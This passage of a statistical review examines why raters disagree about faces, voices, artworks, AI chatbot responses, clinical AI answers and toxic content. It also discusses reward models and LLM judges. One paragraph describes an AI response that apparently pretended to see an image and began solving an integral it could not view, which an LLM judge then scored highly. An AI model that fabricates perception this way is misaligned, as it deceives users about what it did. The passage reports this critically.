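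To see how both figures can be true, put every woman's ratings on a scale with a variance of 1. If two women's ratings have a correlation of $r$, a part with variance $r$ is common to everyone. The remaining $1 - r$ belongs to the individual and consists of private taste and error. Averaging over $k$ women leaves the common part unchanged, but the individual parts largely cancel out, and their variance shrinks to $(1 - r)/k$. The reliability of the average, $R$, is the common part's share of what is left:

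$$R = \frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

Each group had about 47 women, so with $r = 0.2$ the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of (47 × 0.2) / (1 + 46 × 0.2) = 9.4 / 10.2 = 0.92.

Adding raters therefore makes the average more reliable without making the raters agree more. Hönekopp points out that 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.1 would produce an average with a reliability of 0.90. For the paintings, the average precisely measures something that accounts for about a fifth of the variation in one woman's ratings. It may still be the right measure for a gallery choosing one poster for everybody, but it is a poor guide to what a particular visitor will like.

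In an extreme example, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*) asked ten students how much the people in a set of photographs looked like their own mother or father. The students had different parents, so the question had a different answer for each of them and they had no reason to agree. The average correlation between their ratings of unfamiliar faces was just 0.08, yet Cronbach's alpha was 0.48. By the Spearman-Brown formula, alpha would rise to about 0.87 with 80 such students.

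An average also doesn't show which items people disagree about. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) selected two sets of four images with the same average beauty. Fifty people gave similar ratings to the images in one set and widely varying ratings to those in the other. When 52 new participants tried to predict their own ratings, they could estimate their average for a set but not how much their ratings would vary within it.

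### The private share depends on the question

Kramer and colleagues also studied five other judgements, with ten students for each. The students rated photographs of 200 celebrities, half of whom were famous only in their own countries and therefore unfamiliar. They did not know beforehand that they would have to rate all the photographs again in the same session.

When students judged how masculine or feminine the unfamiliar faces looked, their first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.87, and different students' ratings had a correlation of 0.79. They agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves. For dominance, the corresponding figures were 0.62 and 0.37, which leaves much more room for private taste. The first beholder index gives the following private shares:

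| Judgement | Unfamiliar faces | Familiar faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18% | 13% |
| Gender | 21% | 14% |
| Attractiveness | 31% | 42% |
| Trustworthiness | 41% | 55% |
| Dominance | 55% | 44% |
| Resemblance to own parent | 82% | 80% |

The extremes are reassuring, because the index is low for visible characteristics and high for a question that is private by design. The middle rows are less certain. Dominance looks more private than trustworthiness for unfamiliar faces but less private for familiar ones, and with only ten students for each judgement, this could easily be chance.

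Larger studies have found the same broad pattern. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, collected ratings from 993 people in two experiments. In the first, about 30 people judged each characteristic from recordings of the German greeting "Guten Morgen". Shared impressions outweighed personal ones for the speaker's gender, age and health, while the two were about equal for attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness. Unlike Leder and colleagues, Lavan and Sutherland calculated confidence intervals, which showed that the differences for gender, age and health were larger than sampling error would explain. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found more shared than personal variation in judgements of masculinity,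 and the reverse for trustworthiness.

People can agree about one quality of a picture while disagreeing about whether they like it. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) asked 100 students in Vienna to rate abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales. The first index was 0.34 for how warm or cold a work seemed, but 0.86 for how much the students liked it and 0.97 for how interesting they found it. The half who were studying art history did not consistently agree with one another more than the psychology students did, so training in a subject evidently doesn't always make people's judgements more alike.

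These figures come from only three artworks, so the estimate of shared taste is imprecise. When Specker and colleagues repeated the study with 50 new participants, the index for liking was almost the same (0.85), but the index for how happy or sad a work seemed fell from 0.41 to 0.21. They advise using the index to judge whether private or shared evaluation predominates, and not relying on its exact value.

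The answer format may also matter. An earlier version of *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reported that yes/no answers increased the shared part of the variation, but the published abstract no longer lists yes/no answers among the conditions studied. If the effect is real, figures from seven-point scales overstate how personal the answers are in the many labelling tasks that offer only two options.

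### How much is stable in the first place?

A study of voices shows that personal taste can account for a large share of the stable variation in ratings but only a modest share of all the variation. For *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recorded 22 trained singers performing three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria. The singers also spoke the words as if to an adult and as if to a baby. 62 listeners in Frankfurt, aged 22 to 85, rated how much they liked each of the 330 recordings, and did so again within two weeks.

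The first index ranged from 0.59 for speech to a baby to 0.75 for speech to an adult, with pop singing at 0.74 and both lullabies and opera at 0.61. But listeners' first and second ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average, ranging from −0.13 to 0.78 across listeners. Roughly half of the variation in a typical listener's ratings was therefore not repeatable. Private taste made up most of the remainder, so it might account for a third of the total. Cronbach's alpha was still between 0.90 and 0.95 for every style, so it would not have revealed either the private taste or the unrepeatable variation.

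People agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, although Bruder and colleagues had predicted the most agreement about lullabies and the least about opera, on the theory that people share more taste in natural and universal things. People agreed most about speech to a baby, apparently because many of them disliked it. The private shares were consistently high across styles, but the theory predicted agreement poorly.

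Some researchers have reported a much larger private share by using a different calculation. For *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 people to rate the beauty of everyday photographs, and 59 others to rate a selection twice in one session. The paper attributes 19% of the variation to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to unrepeatable differences. Its conclusion that personal taste contributes three times as much as shared taste depends on squaring the correlations. Under the model used to derive the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between two people is already the shared part of the variance, so it does not need to be squared. The unsquared correlations are about 0.40 between people and 0.88 within a person, which gives roughly 40% shared taste, 48% personal taste and 12% error. The private share of stable taste is then a little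 over half, close to what Hönekopp found for faces.

### What else can change the index

The choice of items has a very large effect on the first index. When Hönekopp recalculated it using only the faces with middling average ratings, it rose to 0.84. With only the most and least attractive quarters of the faces, it fell to 0.35. Private taste barely differed between the two sets, with a rater-by-item component of 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the extremes. The item component, which reflects shared taste, was only 0.13 for the middling faces but 1.26 for the extremes, because the middling faces were similar in general appeal. Similarly, a team that collects only borderline comments will find that more of the stable variation in its ratings is personal, even if its raters have ordinary views.

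Other kinds of variety can also increase private taste. Lavan and Sutherland found that both the personal and the shared parts shrank when the voices or faces were less varied. Hönekopp's middling faces were alike only in average appeal, which may be why private taste stayed constant there. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces from some 7,000 people and also found that more varied, natural images increased the differences between raters. No single figure can therefore describe how personal taste is in general. Hönekopp defends the estimate of one half by arguing that the faces resembled the range of people someone might meet when looking for a partner.

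The results also depend on who was tested, and many of these samples are narrow. Leder and colleagues tested only young heterosexual women, and 53 of Kramer and colleagues' 60 students were women. A more diverse group might disagree more, although Hönekopp's mixed sample of raters and faces raised the index by only 0.07. None of these studies covered judgements of offensive language or the quality of AI answers, so their percentages can't be applied to those tasks.

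People may also share the same taste but use the scale differently. The first index removes differences in general level, such as Jessica's low ratings, but not differences in spread. If one person gives masculine faces a 7 and feminine faces a 1, and another gives them a 6 and a 2, they rank the faces the same way, but the index counts part of the difference as private taste. This probably helps explain why the index gives a private share of 21% for gender, even though students' ratings correlated with each other's about nine-tenths as strongly as with their own repeat ratings.

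Correlations provide a check because they ignore both the level and the spread of ratings. For the abstract paintings, two women's ratings had a correlation of about 0.2, while a woman's own ratings a week apart had a correlation of 0.71. Dividing the first by the second suggests that 28% of stable taste was shared and 72% was private, which is close to the index of 0.74. Differences in level and spread therefore can't account for most of the private variation in that study. Hönekopp's rankings support the same conclusion for faces. In the second experiment, at least one person ranked the face with the highest average rating first out of 60, and another ranked it thirtieth. These were the most extreme opinions among 31 people, so they exaggerate the contrast, but differences in how people use a seven-point scale would not change the order in which they rank the faces.

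## Why do people disagree about which AI response is better?

AI responses can be wrong as well as unappealing, so judgements about them are harder to interpret than ratings of faces or paintings. Two raters may prefer different responses because their tastes differ, because one of them missed a mistake, or because the user's request was unclear. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how common each reason is. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had released only combined labels. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

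MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and either called it a tie or judged one response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues worked out preferences from the scores. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

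They call a pair "diverging" if its raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had a rater who significantly preferred it. Agreement was low in both datasets. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

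Users of the original HelpSteer2 release could not have seen this disagreement. The release left out the pairs that raters disagreed on most and, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, included only the raters' mean scores.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

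| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | How to read an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | When to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to hold back | 16% | 0% |
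| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether there is a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response gave a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user's request had two reasonable readings: "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database software). One response described itself in character as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

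MultiPref has far more disputes about safety and refusals, probably because some of its prompts come from a collection of potentially harmful requests. The mix of causes therefore depends on the prompts, so these percentages don't describe disagreements about AI responses in general.

### How much of this is personal taste?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Their conclusion is plausible for the necklace question, but it is stronger than their evidence supports.

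The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters to explain their choices. Their agreement about the causes was moderate. Kappa, which counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. They also didn't label pairs on which raters agreed. Many pairs differ in length, so a length difference may be nearly as common among the agreed pairs, in which case it would explain little of the disagreement.

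Two of the categories don't fit the description of personal taste. The "errors" category combines raters who miss a false statement, which is a mistake, with raters who notice it but can reasonably disagree about how much it matters. When a request is unclear, the flaw is in the item. If the user had written "reply only with what the server would print", raters who disagreed about the database prompt might have chosen the same response.

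Each rater also judged each pair only once, so some of the splits may be momentary noise. Suppose all four raters have the same underlying preference about a pair, but each independently gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. They will all agree with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 66%, so about 34% of pairs will split without any difference in taste.

Real raters may waver more than that. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's answers were consistent 68% of the time. If the inconsistency came only from people randomly giving the opposite of their real preference, they would have done so 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four such raters with the same underlying preference would split on 59% of pairs, and kappa would be about 0.36 if the two responses won equally often. These figures are rough because the retest was small and counted a switch to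 "about the same" as a change, while Zhang and colleagues required at least one significant preference. Still, momentary noise could plausibly produce much of the divergence they found.

### What reward models do with divided pairs

Most reward models give each response a single score, $r$. The widely used Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer response A to response B:

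$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model should give similar scores to two responses when people disagree about which is better. Otherwise, training a language model on those scores will push it towards one side's preference as strongly as if everyone agreed. To see what happens in practice, they trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 unseen pairs.

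One of these models, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps when raters disagreed as similar to those when they agreed on a winner, but in this model they are about halfway between the gaps for agreed winners and those for ties.

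The researchers got clearer evidence by testing whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify the pairs on which raters significantly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that divided raters as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models that give each response a single score, including two large published ones, reached between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority label didn't help, because the model still represented each response with only one number.

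Their alternative is a distributional reward model. It predicts a mean, $\mu$, and a standard deviation, $\sigma$, for each response, so that the reward is a bell curve covering the different values people might place on it. The difference between two responses is then also a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

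The term $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to value similar responses similarly. During training, $\rho$ is larger for pairs that more raters called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The same limits apply in the negative direction for B. The area under the curve within each range is the predicted share of raters giving that answer, and training brings these shares closer to the real ones.

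Suppose the difference has a mean of 0.5 for two pairs of responses, but a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The model predicts that half of the raters will prefer A in both cases. In the first pair, almost all the others will call it a tie, and only 2% of raters will prefer B. In the second, 31% will prefer B, and about half of those will prefer it significantly. A model that gives each response a single score would treat the two pairs identically if the gap were half a point in both.

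On MultiPref, this approach raised AUROC to 0.615, from 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Both models predicted individual raters' choices with about 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the distribution of raters' 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best single-score model, though its accuracy was about two points lower. The gain of about 0.16 on each dataset is substantial, but an AUROC of 0.615 still means that the model gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten. The model also learns from single answers, so its wide curves may reflect unsure raters as well as raters with different tastes.

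### What an LLM judge does with them

Zhang and colleagues also gave the pairs to an LLM judge, using a prompt from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

They argue that an ideal judge would call a pair a tie when raters are divided. But a tie would also hide the division, since it would look the same as when everyone found the responses equally good. If three of four raters prefer a response, a judge that picks it at least identifies the majority view. The more serious problem is that the judge consistently favoured particular ways of handling contested requests. When one response complied and the other refused, and raters disagreed about which was better, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal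 18% of the time. For unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations, and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. A developer who had deliberately chosen to refuse or to ask in these cases would therefore get lower scores.

The researchers then used their distributional model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge. In 21 of the 50 prompts ranked as most divisive, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, one response asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them.

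One of the three highest-ranked prompts linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. A response that thanked the user for the image and began calculating received 8 out of 10, while one that said it couldn't view images received 3. If the first model hadn't seen the image either, its answer was a fabrication, and preferring it is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a benchmark from penalising a defensible policy, but it could also remove prompts like this one, where the judge's preference needs correcting.

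### PRISM and the choice of responses

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain little information about who the raters were or what they valued. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey and then talked to AI models about subjects of their own choosing. The researchers encouraged them to raise personally important or controversial topics as well as ordinary ones. Each opening message received up to four responses from a pool of 21 models, and participants rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, but did not show participants the number or define a good response for them.

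Most participants in the survey agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. They also had no overall favourite model. In the representative US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others.

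That result doesn't show how much tastes differ, because the participants asked different questions and a model can answer one well and another badly. With four responses to choose from, random choices would give each model 25%, so 45% is a considerable lead. Kirk and colleagues did find participants who asked the same thing, such as "Does God exist?", but rated the responses differently. However, PRISM has only one rater for each conversation and no second round of ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a partial substitute for a retest, checking whether a rater's scores vary less within a theme than across randomly chosen prompts.

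Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had three to five raters per pair, although the paper describes Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with overlapping raters. Judgements from ten or more people show much more clearly how opinion divides.

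The same researchers also found that the responses in a dataset limit the disagreements it can contain. They surveyed 15,000 people using hand-picked responses that expressed different values, and people in every country differed widely in which they preferred. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. These responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Four responses sampled from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

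Raters can't reveal a disagreement about values when both responses express the same values. For example, a grieving user might want a response that draws on religious faith, but if both responses are secular, the user can choose only by length, tone or layout. A dataset of similar responses may therefore make people's preferences look more superficial than they are. This may help explain why style dominates the causes of disagreement listed in *Diverging Preferences*.

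### Do experts agree more?

If raters disagreed mainly because they were careless or lacked knowledge, experts should agree much more. Physicians do agree fairly well about whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging AI answers reached an average kappa of 0.61.

Physicians sometimes disagree about which of two answers to a clinical question is better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 US physicians to compare answers to real questions in their own specialties. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify an answer and between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy,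 usefulness, sources and completeness. The answers came from four advanced systems, so many pairs may have been close in quality, which would lower kappa. As a group, the physicians clearly favoured OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, but they rated it more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 in only 38% of comparisons between the two. In the rest, they called a tie or preferred Claude.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), in which clinicians and laypeople rated AI medical answers, reports a reliability of 0.49 for the average of five clinicians and 0.50 for the average of ten laypeople. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two individual clinicians' ratings would correlate at about 0.16 and two laypeople's at about 0.09. Individual clinicians therefore agreed with each other slightly more than individual laypeople did, although the two groups rated different qualities.

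The largest analysis of physicians' disagreement is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). It covers 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI health answers. In each decision, a physician judged whether a response met a particular criterion, such as seeking missing information. Usually two physicians judged each combination of response and criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

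Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in the decisions to differences in physicians' general strictness and 15.8% to the criteria. The remaining 81.8%, which they describe as disagreement specific to the case, also includes real differences between responses that met a criterion and responses that didn't, because their model has no term for the case itself. Two raters disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes/no decisions the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, including the small part due to strictness. The analysis can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary noise, because no physician judged the same case twice.

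It does identify one avoidable cause of disagreement, which is missing or unclear information in the prompt. A separate group of physicians had marked which prompts had this problem and which raised questions that medicine hasn't settled. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing or unclear information, 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty was purely medical, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unsettled, but make different assumptions about the patient when details are missing. This supports treating an underspecified request as a flaw in the item, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

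Raters can disagree much more about responses on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses on eight qualities. Only 9% to 30% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different clinical priorities, which the paper summarises as safety, engagement with the patient and attention to culture.

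Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible professional philosophies instead of measurement error. The interviews make this credible, but people can also find a principle to justify a score they have already given. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in strictness, since the general level of the psychiatrists' ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians agreed well on the same subject in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Their task and rating scheme differed from the psychiatrists', which suggests that the psychiatrists' low agreement depended partly on what the researchers asked them to rate.

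### When experts can't reproduce or explain their scores

An expert's judgement may also be hard to specify. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied three language-technology researchers and six IT industry workers. These nine experts had scored the technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market need, market size and competitive advantage of AI-generated business proposals based on patents. The team then tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

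Without any information about the expert it was imitating, the model matched that expert's score exactly between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Training it on some of an expert's scores raised the average match from 16% to 33%. The researchers also tried editing the model directly, using a few examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the results worse for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that the criteria they described afterward differed from the ones they had used.

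The edited models matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how much each quality depends on outside knowledge and values, but market size also calls for outside knowledge and was among the easiest to match, at 34%. Random guessing would match more than 4% of scores on a scale of 20 points or fewer, so the models were probably using a different part of the scale from the experts. These results measure how well one small model imitated the experts and don't directly show how much the experts disagreed.

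The experts also scored some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores were repeated, but the percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. Still, these changes complicate the paper's view that disagreement between experts reflects legitimate differences in professional judgement. If an expert's own score often moves by a point, a one-point difference between two experts is weak evidence that their standards differ.

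Even when raters are experts, it therefore still matters what kind of question they are answering. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates factual criteria for AI-written medical notes from criteria that require judgement. Whether a note preserved an instruction about emergency care is a factual question, so reviewers should resolve any disagreement about it. But clinicians can have good reasons to differ about whether a note is complete enough, and the paper advises keeping that disagreement as information. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement about which warnings from an AI auditor were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgement the researchers treated as correct.

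## Do raters' backgrounds explain what they find offensive or harmful?

People with different identities, experiences and beliefs may find different things offensive or harmful. If so, lasting disagreements between raters should partly match their social groups. Researchers have often tested this by comparing groups' average ratings, but a large study can detect even a tiny difference between averages. The evidence would be stronger if the differences between groups were also larger than the differences within them, and if a rater's background helped to predict labels that the researchers hadn't seen, including those of new raters.

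### Beliefs and toxicity labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords that didn't refer to anyone's identity. The participants also answered questionnaires about seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted speech and respect for tradition.

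Beliefs predicted ratings of the prejudiced posts much better than race or gender did. People who scored higher for racist beliefs found the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about 26% of the variation in participants' average ratings. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, or 1% of the variation, partly because 13% of the participants were Black. The correlation for gender was about 0.16.

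Conservatives and people with more racist beliefs gave lower toxicity ratings to the prejudiced posts but higher ratings to posts in African American English. A general difference in leniency would have moved both ratings in the same direction, so these raters must have weighed the features of the posts differently.

The correlation of −0.51 probably overstates how well beliefs explain a single label. The racism questionnaire measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that racism against Black people isn't a big deal, so rating that post is close to answering the questionnaire again. Averaging over five posts also cancels some of the momentary noise in each label. In a second study, Sap and colleagues collected six ratings for each of 571 posts from a pool of 173 people. Racist beliefs still predicted ratings of the prejudiced posts,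 but race, gender and political leaning were no longer significantly associated with them. This study had fewer participants and measured each attitude with one question, so it could easily have missed weaker effects.

### DICES and the safety of chatbots

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups. They removed 19 for poor work, and the remaining 104 each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as judging the conversation unsafe. On average, raters judged about a third of the conversations unsafe.

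Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the long history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. This is plausible, but they chose the example from 350 conversations, and with groups this small, chance would produce a gap this large in a few of them. About a third of each group also disagreed with their group's majority.

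Homan and colleagues then analysed these ratings together with an earlier set, for a total of 252 raters from the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. They looked for intersectional effects, where a combination of identities affects ratings in a way that each identity alone would not predict. Ethnicity and gender interacted strongly, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Education had an unusual effect among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them, so one or two people could have produced this result.

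A rater's role may matter as much as their identity. Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The experts write the guidelines for such evaluations, so they may have applied a policy while the other raters reported their own impressions. Each person rated a conversation only once, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

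### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. Suppose two equally large groups rate how offensive a comment is on a scale from 0 to 100. The first group averages 55 and the second averages 45. The ratings within each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A study with 100 people from each group would detect this 10-point gap about 94% of the time.

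The groups still overlap heavily. About 31% of the second group give a higher rating than the first group's average. A randomly chosen member of the first group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the second only 64% of the time. Group membership accounts for 6% of the variance in ratings.

Knowing someone's group therefore hardly helps a researcher guess their rating. Without knowing the group, the best guess is 50, which is wrong by 16.5 points on average. Knowing the group changes the best guess to 55 or 45, but only reduces the average error to 16.0 points.

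Real differences can be smaller than this. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, from 637 people. They recruited similar numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and asked each person how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows how often a member of the first group would give a higher rating than a member of the second, where 50% means no difference.

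| Groups compared | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for diverse viewpoints. Differences between demographic groups are statistically significant, but even the largest is smaller than the gap in the example above, so a person's group poorly predicts their view.

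They also calculated a cohesion index, which divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. Most groups scored close to 1, so their members agreed with one another about as much as with outsiders. The clearest exceptions were Black raters from Generation Z (1.39) and Black millennials (1.30). *GRASP* (2023) reports values as low as 0.60 for some age groups from the Indian cultural region, whose members agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

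The index partly reflects how consistently people answer. Suppose everyone holds the same views, but one group answers more carelessly. Its members will agree with each other less often than with outsiders, because comparing two members involves two careless answers instead of one. The index will then fall below 1. Likewise, a high value may reflect unusually careful answers as well as a distinctive shared view.

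### Does background predict a rater's labels?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether raters' demographics help predict their labels. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 American raters, who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline model learned each rater's labelling habits separately. They then added a component shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation.

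The extra component made no significant difference. The model's score on F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels, rose from 62.2 to 62.3 for women and fell from 68.0 to 67.7 for men. The model did just as well when the researchers shuffled raters into random groups. However, the baseline had already learned from each person's own labels, so a group average could add little information.

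In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five tasks, including judgements of offensiveness, politeness and the safety of the DICES conversations. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. The researchers then tested the model on raters whose labels were not used in training.

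For new texts judged by familiar raters, background information improved the predictions, but the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For unfamiliar raters, background information barely improved the predictions.

To find out why background had helped with familiar raters, the researchers compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters whose combination was common. The gains came mainly from the unique combinations. If only one rater was a Black woman aged 25 to 29 with a high-school education, that description identified her, so the model learned how she labelled texts rather than how Black women or people in their twenties do.

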